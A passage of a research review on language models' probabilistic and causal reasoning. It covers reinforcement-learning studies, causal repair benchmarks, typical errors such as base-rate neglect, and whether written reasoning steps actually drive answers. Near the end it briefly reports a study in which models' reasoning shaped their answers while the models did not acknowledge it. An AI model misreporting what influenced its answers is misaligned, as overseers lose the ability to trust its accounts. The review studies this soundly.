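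It is less obvious why the belief loss returns with more features. The outcome depends only on how many features are present, but the prompt doesn't include this rule. For a new case with two of the five features, 50 past cases have the same number of features, but only five on average have exactly the same features. If two of those five had a positive outcome, counting exact matches gives 40%, even if the proportion among all 50 is quite different.

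When Sun and colleagues used the frequency among exact matches as the correct answer, GPT-5.5's regret with reasoning fell to about zero at both three and five features. The model had apparently counted the matching cases correctly and acted on the result. Without reasoning, its regret at five features fell only from 0.034 to about 0.024. By contrast, GPT-5.4 Mini's estimates without reasoning were closer to the proportion among all cases with the same number of features, which explains why its belief loss was lower than with reasoning. Counting exact matches is not the best method when there are few of them and a simpler pattern holds.

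### What training on probability problems transfers

Sun and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for accurate probabilities, good decisions or both. The model could reason briefly before each answer. One of the three tasks was to forecast hail from a weather description and decide whether to issue a warning. The table shows the change in loss on this task, with more negative numbers meaning larger improvements.

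| What the training rewarded | Belief loss | Total regret, decision asked separately | Total regret, decision after stating a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | −0.125 | −0.024 | −0.111 |
| Decisions | −0.020 | −0.184 | −0.032 |
| Both, in separate examples | −0.136 | −0.159 | −0.123 |
| Probability, then a matching decision | −0.136 | −0.008 | −0.122 |

More accurate probabilities led to much better decisions only when the model wrote down its probability just before deciding. Training on decisions alone improved the decisions but did not make the stated probabilities much more accurate, so the model may have learned to choose a warning directly from the weather. Rewarding accurate probabilities and good decisions in separate examples worked whether or not the model wrote down its probability first.

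The improvements carried over to costs that the model had not seen in training. On another task, based on clinical notes, some improvements also carried over to decisions that included a third option, deferring. But the researchers trained a separate copy of the model for each task, so the results do not show whether training a model to forecast hail also makes it better at diagnosis.

### Training on causal problems

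Lu and colleagues, whose ten-variable networks appeared in earlier sections, used reinforcement learning to train models on questions from all three rungs of the causal ladder. The models wrote out their reasoning and received most of their reward only if the final probabilities were correct. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of the same models to answer directly. Each copy learned from questions on a single rung.

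The models with 7 and 32 billion parameters did better with reinforcement learning than with direct training on association and intervention questions, and also on rungs of the causal ladder they had not trained on. After reinforcement learning, their solutions more often worked through the network incrementally instead of by brute force, and they made fewer mistakes such as treating an intervention as an observation. The advantage of reinforcement learning was greatest on more complex questions, while direct training tended to do better on simpler ones.

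The 3-billion-parameter model did worse with reinforcement learning than with direct training on every rung. After reinforcement learning, it often stated an answer without calculating. Its calculations had rarely succeeded before training, so there were few correct attempts to reward.

Models of every size showed the same weakness on counterfactual questions, and direct training remained better. Interventions were easier than associations, though, so difficulty did not always increase from rung to rung. This was because the prompt stated the whole network, so setting a variable from outside took less calculation than working backwards from an observation. The result supports the earlier suspicion that the amount of arithmetic matters more than the rung.

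Training on counterfactual questions worked better when the questions were about computer programs. According to *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), reinforcement learning on such questions also improved answers to counterfactual word problems, while the gains from training on example solutions did not transfer to them. The improvement from reinforcement learning grew with model size. On the code questions, a trained Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters did about as well as the untrained 72-billion-parameter version. Lu and colleagues suggest that their weaker results come partly from strict scoring and harder arithmetic.

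One obstacle to such training is a shortage of causal questions with known answers, since nobody can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) had a language model build artificial causal systems as Python programs, adding one variable at a time. Running the program gives the correct answer to any question about an intervention. For counterfactual questions, a search first finds hidden inputs that could have produced the observed values, and the program then runs again with those inputs and the counterfactual change.

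The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on its own solutions, keeping only those whose answers the program confirmed. The training systems had meaningless four-letter variable names. The test used new systems of this kind and others with medical names, which the model had not trained on. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Meaningless names | Medical names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 14.7 | 18.3 |
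| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 39.2 | 31.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 22.5 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 25.8 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.7 | 60.9 |

The scores are low partly because the model had to predict every variable in the system. Training more than doubled the small model's accuracy on the kind of system it was trained on, but only about half of that improvement carried over when the variables had medical names. On those medical versions, the newer Qwen3-4B did better than the trained model without any causal training.

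Starting with systems of two variables and working up to eight, with the improved model generating new solutions at each stage, worked better than training only on the smallest or largest systems. Training on code gave better results on medical systems described in words than training on verbal descriptions did, and training on code first and then on verbal descriptions worked best. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters improved about as much when trained on systems it had built itself as on systems built by GPT-5.

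### The newest models on causal tests

The prompts in these training studies describe the whole causal system. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) instead hid the system and let models collect evidence by requesting observations or running experiments. It tested 17 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

In one part of the test, models are told what to find out, such as whether one variable affects another. Nine models answered at least 96% of these questions correctly with at least one of the programs that managed their requests and analysis. With a program that split the work into separate stages, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 100%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 62%, below GPT-4o's 74%. The choice of program made a large difference under the four-turn limit, so GPT-6 Astra's low score is poor evidence about its causal reasoning.

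The other part is a repair task in which the output of a greenhouse, data centre or other system has dropped, and the model has 15 experiments to find out which of about 25 controls to change. The obvious fix is often wrong, for example because a confounder makes a control look harmful when turning it up would help. To pass, a model has to recover at least 90% of the possible improvement and explain the causes correctly.

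GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was among the best on the specified questions, stayed below 4%, as did every open-weight model. Without the explanation requirement, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 53% of cases. A simple script that ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them succeeded in 51%. No model fixed more than 6% of the systems with two independent causes.

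Part of the difficulty was keeping track of evidence, because the standard setup showed a model only its latest result and its own notes. GPT-6 Astra passed 56% of cases when it had the full conversation history, compared with 41% in its first standard run. Models that found a working fix during their experiments almost always recommended it, so the main problem was finding one, and a prompt to think step by step does not specify which experiment to run.

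### Does a request for steps still help?

With built-in reasoning switched off, asking for steps often adds little, because many current models write out steps anyway. This explains why Qwen4-Max gained only 2.7 points on competition mathematics over requested direct answers, but 16.0 over forced ones. Ariel and colleagues found that 79% of the requested answers ran past 16 tokens. All 80 long answers sampled from this model contained at least one reasoning step.

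If the 79% of answers that were long had already received the full benefit of reasoning, only the other 21% could have improved. The expected gain would then be 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 that the researchers found. When a prompt for school arithmetic did not mention showing working, nearly every answer from their 29 open-weight models was long. For such questions, adding "Let's think step by step" mostly prompts the models to do what they already do by default.

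Evidence on probability and causal questions is more limited for models with built-in reasoning switched on. Neither of the two Bayesian studies also varied whether the prompt asked for steps. According to OpenAI's guide, its o-series models don't need to be asked for them. More specific instructions can still have a large effect. Splitting the PC algorithm into separate prompts helped o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and telling Gemini 2.5 Pro not to simulate changed its method and made its answer worse. Since these models reason without being asked, the method a prompt prescribes is probably what matters.

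The measured gain from switching reasoning on depends on the baseline, as does the gain from a prompt. Ariel and colleagues used school arithmetic to compare eight models that have a reasoning mode. In 11 of the 28 pairs, which model gained more depended on whether the models were asked or forced to answer directly in the baseline.

### Reasoning or model size?

Whether a model reasons can matter more than its size. On the decision test with three features, GPT-5.4 Mini with reasoning had less than half the regret of GPT-5.5 without it (0.011 against 0.029). OpenAI has not published the size of either model, but its Mini versions are smaller. With five features, the difference between the two models was within the margin of error.

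The ProteinWorld results support the same conclusion. Qwen2.5 32B, which has no reasoning mode, gave probabilities far from the correct ones, while models of similar size came close with reasoning on. Two of those models use only about 3 or 4 billion parameters per token. They are also newer than Qwen2.5, but they did poorly with reasoning off, so better general training cannot explain the difference.

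*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares the effects of reasoning and model size on general reasoning tasks by estimating, after each step, how likely the model is to reach the right answer. The share of responses in which this probability was high from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61% with reasoning on, and from 25% to 39% as model size increased.

Model size still matters. A model needs some initial ability before training can improve its reasoning, which is shown by the 3-billion-parameter model that failed on ten-variable networks. Larger models can also benefit more from the same training, as they did on counterfactual word problems. The effect of size is less clear for prompted steps because it depends on the baseline. Ariel and colleagues tested eight series of models, each from one developer, on competition mathematics. Larger models gained more in seven series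 when the baseline was requested answers, but in only four when it was forced answers.

Longer reasoning does not always improve results. Gemini 3.1 Pro had about the same regret at low and high reasoning effort (0.005 for both with three features, and 0.020 at low effort and 0.018 at high effort with five). On ProteinWorld, models often found the correct posterior and then spent thousands more tokens checking it. Extra tokens help when a model would otherwise run out before finishing, as Qwen3-8B did under tight limits, but they add little once the model has completed the calculation.

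## Which mistakes do written steps leave in place?

As of 2026, strong models that reason before answering make few mistakes on short probability and causal problems that state all the numbers. They still make mistakes when they have to notice a misleading correlation on their own or assign their own numbers to vague evidence. In some tests, working through the steps made their answers worse.

### Treating an association as an effect

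The first section's medical example is a case of Simpson's paradox. The treatment helps both groups of patients but looks harmful to anyone who compares only the overall recovery rates.

Selection bias arises when the data cover only some cases and the way they were selected creates a correlation. In the car example, flat batteries and empty tanks are independent, each with probability 0.1, so of 1,000 cars, 90 have only a flat battery, 90 have only an empty tank and 10 have both. A mechanic sees only the 190 cars that don't start. Of these, 10% of the cars with an empty tank have a flat battery, while all of the cars with fuel do. The two faults look strongly related in the workshop, although neither affects the other.

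In *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on these two mistakes and 13 other causal challenges. For each challenge, they simulated five datasets of more than 500 rows and wrote five versions of the question. For Simpson's paradox, the easiest version names the confounder and asks whether the paradox is present, while the hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome.

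In one condition, the prompt contained the question, the raw data and the instruction "Provide your analysis without using code." In the other, the model saw ten rows of data and wrote a Python program, which the researchers ran before asking the model to interpret the results. Du and colleagues call the first condition direct prompting, but the model could write out steps, so the comparison is between analysis in words and analysis with code. GPT-4o awarded points according to a detailed marking scheme, and the scores are percentages of the points available.

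| Model | Simpson's paradox, words | Simpson's paradox, code | Selection bias, words | Selection bias, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7 | 22.3 | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.3 | 47.4 | 7.2 | 18.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.7 | 62.3 | 8.8 | 32.0 |
| o4-mini | 46.9 | 76.0 | 36.0 | 48.0 |
| Average of ten models | 30.6 | 40.8 | 10.8 | 17.3 |

OpenAI's o4-mini, the only one of these four models trained to reason at length, was best at avoiding both mistakes. Code helped GPT-4.1 more than it helped o4-mini, probably because calculating recovery rates from hundreds of raw rows is hard without running code. Selection bias remained hard to avoid even with code, since a program can calculate a correlation correctly without revealing which cases are missing.

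Hints made a large difference. Across all 15 challenges, o4-mini's score in words fell from 60.7% on the easiest questions to 17.8% on the hardest. Some of this drop comes from the marking. For full marks on selection bias, a reply must state that the two variables are independent and propose a valid correction method, which a model might not mention unless asked. Models may therefore have reached the wrong conclusion less often than they lost marks.

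In a smaller experiment that looked only at conclusions, Du and colleagues simulated the health effects of a drink and named it either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial in all four combinations of name and effect, so its answer didn't depend on the name, but it was wrong in both harmful cases. Models can also report Simpson's paradox where there is none. Given real data on research grants in the Netherlands, every model tested cited either gender bias or Simpson's paradox, although chance could explain the differences between men and women within each discipline.

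Models from 2026 no longer make this mistake when the question makes the intervention clear. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven recent models tables of counts for a treatment, an outcome and a confounder, such as the production line a battery came from, and asked how likely the outcome would be if someone imposed the treatment. The models' answers were almost exact on the five tables that all seven received.

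The mistake can still occur when models investigate by themselves. The repair task in *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues) includes systems in which the observed correlation points in the wrong direction. GPT-6 Astra found a working fix for 56% of them and Claude Opus 5.5 for 38%. When a selection process had filtered the records, the models succeeded in 56% and 58% of cases, respectively. These rates are close to or above each model's average across all types of system, so misleading correlations did not make repair unusually hard. Some of the failures may also come from choosing the right control but the wrong setting.

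### Overlooking evidence from interventions

A model may have experimental results and still rely on the correlation in observational data. *Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) studied this in transformers trained from scratch on artificial systems of 5 to 12 variables. The main models had 25.7 million parameters and processed numbers and symbols, not ordinary language.

Each prompt contained a few records from a system and asked what value Y would take if someone set X to a given value. In the 50 test systems, a hidden confounder made X and Y negatively correlated, although raising X actually raised Y. Xun trained separate models with three kinds of evidence and counted the systems in which each model got the direction of the effect right:

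| Records in the prompt | Right direction | Almost no effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and interventions | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The errors in the first row are unsurprising, since the effect cannot be determined from observations alone when the confounder is hidden. The errors in the second row are more informative because those prompts contained experimental results. The four errors in the last row are about as many as expected by chance, since even a perfect method would get the direction wrong about 9% of the time with such small samples.

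The model given mixed evidence had learned to use interventions but did not use them when the prompt also contained observations. When Xun removed the observations, the model got the direction right in seven of the nine systems with a usable result. Doubling the number of interventions while keeping the observations did not help. In another comparison, the model was right in 31 of 37 systems with one observation in the prompt, 22 with two and 17 with four.

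Training had rewarded copying the observed trend, because confounding affects few pairs of variables and the trend gives the right direction for most questions. A larger model with 0.93 billion parameters still reversed the effect in 14 of 44 systems when it had mixed evidence, compared with 3 of 50 when it had only interventions.

These models could not write out intermediate steps. A written solution might help by first separating the experimental records from the rest, which would have a similar effect to removing the observations, but the study did not test this. Its results are also weak evidence about the commercial models of 2026. Strong agents do seem to use clear results from their own experiments, since in ACED they almost always recommended a working fix once they found one.

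### Probabilities that contradict one another

Two separately reasonable probabilities can be impossible to hold together. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England. The models had to reply with just a number. The researchers then combined the answers into expressions that must equal zero, including

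P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

All four models deviated from zero in much the same way as people do. The deviations were larger when an expression had more positive terms than negative ones. Zhu and Griffiths explain this with a model of human judgement in which someone draws N samples from memory and combines them with a prior of strength β. If θ is the person's underlying probability, the average answer is

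N/(N + 2β) × θ + β/(N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1, which moves answers towards one half. If the three underlying probabilities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the answers will be 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, and the expression will equal 0.34 + 0.26 − 0.50 = 0.10 instead of zero. An expression with two positive and two negative terms would still equal zero, because the added 0.1s cancel. The data cannot rule out the rival explanation that random noise distorts the samples.

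The larger model in each family was more consistent, but no model was fully consistent. The models could reply only with a number, so the study does not show whether written steps would have helped.

Potash tested a harder form of consistency in models that do reason. Suppose a model reads the track record of a news source and thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the source is careful. It also says that a reported claim has a 0.9 chance of being true if the source is careful and 0.5 if not. The claim should then have probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. If the model answers 0.70 when asked about the claim directly, it contradicts itself. Potash measures the gap in log-odds, where a probability p becomes ln[p / (1 − p)]. Here the gap is

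ln(0.70 / 0.30) − ln(0.78 / 0.22) ≈ −0.42

He asked each question in a separate conversation, so the model could not adjust one answer to fit another. The average size of the gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, or less than two percentage points. It was 0.26 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

Asking the same questions in different words helped distinguish unstable answers from lasting contradictions. GLM's gaps mostly varied around zero, so averaging several answers should reduce them. Gemini's gaps often stayed on the same side of zero for a given question, which averaging cannot fix.

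Longer reasoning did not make the answers more consistent. The two most consistent models used about 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM 5.3 and Grok 4.7 used between 4,400 and 7,200. When a model reasoned longer about one wording than another, its gap was no smaller. But the models ran at different effort levels and Potash did not test them with reasoning off, so reasoning may still have helped compared with answering immediately.

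The contradictions were small on the synthetic questions that stated every probability. They were larger when the text used phrases such as "most sources are careful" and the claim depended on several linked facts, with an average gap of 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Some 2026 models therefore still give contradictory probabilities, mainly when they have to supply their own numbers. Asking a model related questions in one conversation may help, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4 31B in *From Prompts to Posteriors*.

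However, updating beliefs consistently does not guarantee accurate answers. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) tested how closely several methods of updating a model's beliefs match Bayes' theorem. *From Prompts to Posteriors* describes their standard as the product of the model's own priors and likelihoods for four fixed hypotheses. Some methods came close to this standard, while others followed learned rules of thumb, which often gave better results on the task.

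This can happen when the model's likelihoods are wrong. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely and a result is twice as probable under the first, so the correct updated probability is 0.67. If a model instead overestimates that ratio as nine, applying Bayes' theorem correctly will give 0.90, and a cautious rule that stops at 0.70 will be closer to the truth. Inconsistency can still be a useful warning. Within each of Potash's models, direct answers were 2.2 to 4.8 times further from the truth when the gap was large than when it was small. Part of that link is unavoidable, because two answers that disagree cannot both be right.

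### Neglecting base rates

*DIAG* (2026) gives an example of a mistake that goes uncorrected in a complete written solution. Machine A makes 60% of a factory's items, and 5% of those are defective. Machine B makes the other 40%, and 3% of those are defective. The task is to find the probability that a defective item came from machine A. A student model learning from a stronger one compared only the defect rates and answered 5/8. It then checked that 5/8 and 3/8 add up to one, but any two shares of a whole would pass this check.

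The solution left out the base rates, the shares of items that each machine makes. Of 1,000 items, machine A makes 600, of which 30 are defective, and machine B makes 400, of which 12 are defective. So machine A makes 30 of the 42 defective items, or 5/7. If machine A made only 1% of the items, the correct answer would fall to 1.7%, but the student's method would still give 62.5%.

Early models were erratic on such problems. *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023) reports that ChatGPT and GPT-4 used Bayes' theorem correctly on a breast cancer screening question in one round of tests, but also that both gave wrong answers. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. It also cites evidence that stating the problem in counts, as in the 1,000 items above, reduces this mistake in both people and language models.

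To find out what written steps contribute, researchers would have to vary the base rates and compare direct answers with written solutions to the same questions. BLInD includes questions of this kind, but its published scores do not separate them from the easier ones. ProteinWorld, which states a prior, comes closer, and reasoning made the models' answers to its questions almost exact. However, in the published example all four proteins start equally likely, so a model that ignored the prior would get the same answer.

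The newest models rarely appear to neglect stated base rates. One group of Potash's questions asks which of three faults a machine has, given the symptoms and how often each fault causes them. All seven models were almost exactly right when the text stated every probability.

Models are less reliable when the prior comes from their own background knowledge. In one example from *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a model assigned a high prior probability to a hypothesis, but gave only 0.51 when the prompt included experimental results. Applying Bayes' theorem to the same prior and evidence gave 0.74.

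*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found a similar overreaction in reasoning models. Its test relies on the fact that a rational agent expects its next update to leave its belief unchanged on average. In the first section's example, green has a prior probability of 0.40. It falls to 0.14 if pink occurs, which has probability 0.61, and rises to 0.80 if pink does not occur. The probability-weighted average of the two is still 0.40. If high probabilities tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, the agent is giving its prior too little weight. The reasoning models showed this pattern, mostly in their first update, which apparently overwrote much of their prior belief.

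The problem is not universal. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude combined their own priors with evidence almost as Bayes' theorem requires when judging whether a man or a woman was a doctor or a nurse, but the order of the questions substantially affected their answers. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, report that, in poker, the older Llama 3.1 70B severely neglected base rates and gave too little weight to what its opponent's actions revealed.

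### Right answers that become wrong

When average accuracy falls, some right answers must have become wrong. In METER, "Let's think step by step" lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on causal discovery by 3.6 points, a net loss of about 150 right answers out of 4,145 questions. More than 150 right answers probably became wrong, because the steps will also have corrected some mistakes. Llama 2 70B also lost at least 17 right answers on BLInD's 100 two-variable questions.

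Such losses do not always show that reasoning itself did harm. Ariel and colleagues found that many models reason even when asked for only the answer, so a request for steps may replace a model's usual reasoning with a worse version. Harm from reasoning is also hard to measure in current models whose reasoning is always on.

Steps can also strengthen a model's existing preference for certain answers. According to *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024), a model may favour some options in a multiple-choice test regardless of the question. Chain-of-thought prompting made this worse, apparently because the model used the steps to justify its preferred option. Prompting the model to reason in several different directions improved its answers. The test did not involve probability problems, but many causal tests also offer a fixed set of options.

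Writing a program adds more chances to fail. In the tests by Du and colleagues, Mistral 7B's average score across all challenges fell from 14.4% when it answered in words to 7.7% when it wrote code, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 17.9% to 12.9%. Faulty programs were the main cause. When the researchers showed the models the error message and let them retry once, the scores rose to 17.6% and 19.0%. Even o4-mini did worse with code on some challenges. Its score for working out which of two variables causes the other fell from 40.8% to 22.6%, though each score comes from only five datasets.

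Potash's results show a similar loss in models from 2026. For each question about a claim, the model gave a direct answer, and a second answer was calculated from its probabilities for the parts. Where the two disagreed strongly, the calculated answer was worse on average for Claude Haiku 5.5 (an error of 1.41 log-odds, against 0.89 for the direct answer) and DeepSeek V4-Pro (1.09 against 0.75). DeepSeek's errors were mainly in its estimates of how likely each hidden state was, so correct arithmetic still gave a bad result. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, however, the calculated answer was closer to the truth in 64% of these cases.

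## Do better scores show that the model reasons through its written steps?

Better scores alone do not show this. A model can write out a full solution but get its answer another way, by working it out internally or recalling it from training data. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) points out that a correct answer with plausible steps looks the same whether the steps led to the answer or only justified it afterwards. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to change the steps and see whether the answer changes.

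### Changing the steps

In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2. Their six tasks were long addition, multiplication, GSM8K and three logic tests, so the results are only indirect evidence about probabilistic and causal reasoning.

The researchers damaged the models' written steps by replacing numbers with random digits or, in the logic tests, by negating the last third of the statements. On four tasks, they also supplied correct steps. Separately, they kept the steps fixed and changed the instruction, for example by adding a hint such as "I think the correct answer is" followed by a wrong answer. Ideally, the answer depends on the steps and not on the hint. The table shows GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy in percent.

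| Task | Own steps | Damaged steps | Correct steps | Own steps, false hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 78.2 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 22.8 |
| Multiplication | 45.4 | 0.0 | 63.8 | 41.2 |
| GSM8K | 74.2 | 1.8 | 100.0 | 74.6 |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 52.0 | 42.7 | 77.7 | 50.3 |
| FOLIO (logic) | 58.8 | 49.5 | – | 56.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 48.0 | 44.0 | – | 43.3 |

On GSM8K, the model's answer followed its written steps almost completely. Damaged steps and correct steps both made little difference, but a false hint lowered the score by 55 points.

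The answer depended only on the steps in four of the 24 combinations of model and task, only on the instruction in five, on both in ten, and on neither in five. These labels come from significance tests, so they partly reflect how many questions each task has. The 1.7-point effect of a false hint on ProofWriter's 600 questions counted as significant, while a 2.5-point effect on FOLIO's 204 questions did not.

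Bao and colleagues also checked whether the steps and answers were correct. In six-digit addition, 65% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's solutions and 74% of GPT-4's had wrong steps but the right answer. In three-digit multiplication, 44% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's solutions and 17% of GPT-4's had correct steps but a wrong answer, because the models failed to collect or add up the partial results. They found neither mismatch in the 200 GSM8K solutions they checked for each model.

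Addition is a special case because the models hardly needed the steps. GPT-4 was right 99.6% of the time when it answered directly. Asking for steps lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 96.2% to 67.4%, even though the content of the steps hardly mattered. The required layout may have caused the drop.

Bao and colleagues conclude that making a model larger does not by itself strengthen the link between its written steps and its answer. Neither Llama 2 model showed the ideal pattern on any task, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each showed it on two. Adding solved examples to the prompt strengthened the link. With two examples, the average effect of changing GPT-3.5 Turbo's steps rose from 20.8 to 25.1 points, and the effect of changing the instruction fell from 12.2 to 5.9.

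### Do reasoning models depend on their steps?

In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), much of the same team, repeated the experiment with reasoning models. They found the ideal pattern in 63% of cases for five reasoning models and 30% for five ordinary ones. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, whose training included reinforcement learning, showed it on five of six tasks. Three smaller models trained on R1's outputs showed it on three of six, no more than the ordinary model Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers therefore attribute the improvement to reinforcement learning rather than to long reasoning itself.

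R1 first reasons at length, then writes a shorter solution and an answer. In multiplication, replacing the long reasoning with random content left accuracy almost unchanged (99.0% against 98.8%), while damaging the shorter solution reduced it to 65.2%. The long reasoning may still have been useful, because the researchers kept the shorter solution fixed, and that solution may already have contained everything useful from the long reasoning.

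Answers that depend on the written steps are also not necessarily more reliable. When the steps were damaged, R1 still used them, and its accuracy in addition fell from 99.6% to 27.8%, while GPT-4's stayed above 99%.

The repeat study also casts doubt on the earlier result about size. For the four models and six tasks common to both studies, seven of the 24 labels changed. Llama 2 70B showed the ideal pattern on two tasks instead of none, while the 7-billion-parameter version still showed it on none. The repeat study made fewer kinds of changes to the prompts and steps, which may explain some of the differences.

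Reinforcement learning does not always strengthen the link, either. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks, rewarding only correct answers. They then cut its reasoning off after each token and measured how likely the model was to give the answer it reached with the full reasoning. If this probability is pₖ after k tokens and p_T after all T tokens, the importance of the reasoning is

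(1/T) × Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are the same. If the probability stays at 0.1 for three quarters of the reasoning and then jumps to 0.9, the importance is about 0.28 (with natural logarithms). If it is 0.9 from the start, the importance is zero.

During training, this measure fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. It rose reliably only where training improved accuracy by more than 50 points. On tasks where the reasoning ended up unimportant and too vague for another model to follow, training the model to answer directly worked about as well or better.

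The two studies are compatible if training makes a model use its written reasoning mainly on tasks it cannot solve otherwise. The model must also be able to carry out the steps. The smallest model trained by Lu and colleagues stopped calculating on ten-variable networks because its calculations had rarely worked. Training can also target the reasoning directly. When Yu and colleagues added rewards for important and understandable reasoning, both qualities improved without any loss of accuracy.

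Researchers have not settled which models depend most on their written steps. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) found that models trained on another model's reasoning relied heavily on their steps, while other reasoning models gave mixed results. Its reasoning tasks were less formal than those of Fu and colleagues.

### What these experiments can miss

A model may process edited steps differently from its own. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that a simple classifier could detect from a model's internal activity whether someone had reworded its reasoning, even when the meaning was the same. A model may also correct an error in the edited steps and give the same answer as before, which makes it look as if the answer didn't depend on the steps.

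*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) replaces a model's internal activity at one step with activity from a version of the problem in which that step has a different result, instead of editing the text. By this measure, text editing overstates how much answers depend on the steps. The more capable of the two models tested depended more on its steps, but a comparison of two models cannot show whether size is the reason.

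A model may also fail to report honestly that its written reasoning influenced its answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models. The reasoning affected the answers, but the models did not acknowledge this.

For probability questions, the size of the gain is some evidence. GPT-4 gained 35 points on BLInD's two-variable problems, so at least 35 in every 100 answers were right only when it wrote more. The content of the steps probably mattered, but this comparison cannot prove it. Bao and colleagues cite an experiment in which models solved algorithmic tasks with meaningless filler tokens in place of steps. In METER, where gains were only a few points, most right answers did not depend on asking for steps.

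### The "causal parrots" argument

Even if an answer does depend on the steps, the steps themselves may come from memory. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argue that language models recite causal facts from their training texts instead of reasoning about causes. The argument has four parts:

1. Observations cannot settle what an intervention would do without some causal assumption.
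2. Texts often state the missing assumptions. A temperature record does not say whether altitude affects temperature, but an encyclopedia article may.
3. Training rewards a model for predicting text, so the model learns which causal statements usually go with which questions.
4. When the model answers a causal question correctly, it does so because it has learned this association, without any understanding of the cause.

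The paper illustrates the second part with the correlation between countries' chocolate consumption and their numbers of Nobel laureates. In a simplified version, half of all countries are rich. A country eats a lot of chocolate only if it is rich and a coin toss comes up heads, and it has many laureates only if it is rich and a separate toss comes up heads. Half of the countries with high chocolate consumption therefore have many laureates. If every country were made to eat a lot of chocolate, only a quarter of all countries would have many laureates, the same share as before. A reader who knows from a text that neither causes the other can correctly answer one quarter without an experiment.

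The first two parts are well founded, but the last is a conjecture. The researchers say that proving it would require identifying the source of the causal facts in the training data and showing that those facts are the best answers in terms of training error. They consider this infeasible or extremely difficult, so they test only whether models give correct causal answers, which cannot show where a right answer came from.

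The argument is also weaker for questions that state their causal assumptions. The medical example in the first section states that severity affects both treatment and recovery. The first part of the argument does not rule out calculating the treatment's effect from that information.

One of the paper's own tests is of this kind, with questions such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 answered 45% of 20 such questions correctly without worked examples and 100% with them. GPT-4 answered them all correctly without examples, though an earlier version of the paper may have been in its training data. On 15 questions that used everyday words or invented ones such as "Quab" and "Blaong", worked examples raised GPT-3's score from 5 to 11 and GPT-4's from 13 to 15.

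Zečević and colleagues object that worked examples give the model a procedure that it can copy without understanding. Two weaker models improved largely by giving the same answer to every question, and always answering "yes" to the 20 questions scores 75%. But a model can hardly have memorised what an invented thing like a Quab causes. It may have memorised the general rule that causes form chains, but applying that rule to new names requires working from the stated premises.

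### When memory helps

Bao and colleagues report that Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues took a more favourable view in 2023, finding that language models did well on several causal tests and suggesting that the models can use knowledge from training to build causal graphs. This would be useful because the direction of a graph's arrows often can't be determined from the data alone.

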